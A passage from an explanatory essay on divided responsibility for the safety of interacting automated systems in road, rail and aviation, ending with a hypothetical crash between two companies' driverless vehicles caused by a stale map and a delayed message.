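Responsibility can be unclear even inside one vehicle. Regulators are considering whether to approve driving systems separately from the vehicles that carry them, as they already do with tyres. According to a British paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid assessing the same system again for every model of car, but the requirements would be hard to divide, companies might withhold information from each other and legal responsibility could be unclear. Uber's test car in Tempe combined systems from two companies.

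In rail and aviation, a single organisation often has authority over both of the systems that interact. A railway's infrastructure manager can refuse to let equipment onto its line, and ICAO could give TCAS precedence over controllers' instructions because it sets the rules for both pilots and controllers. That authority helps only if someone uses it to examine the connected systems as a whole, and on the Cambrian line even the independent assessor missed the weakness.

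No organisation has equivalent control over every vehicle, map and message on the roads. The EU AI Act includes a duty to monitor how AI systems interact, but it leaves vehicles, trains and aircraft mainly to their own sector's rules. A city or motorway operator could commission a joint hazard analysis, using a method such as STPA, before it allows several driverless fleets to operate. Each company would have to disclose how its vehicles respond to old maps and late messages, and the city or operator would need the power to insist on changes.

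Suppose one company's car brakes sharply because its cameras detect a lane line that is missing from its map. Another company's truck hits it from behind because the last message the truck received showed the car travelling at a steady speed. Both companies may have met every standard they adopted. Investigators could later reconstruct how the old map and the old message combined to cause the crash, but none of those standards clearly required anyone to study that combination beforehand.
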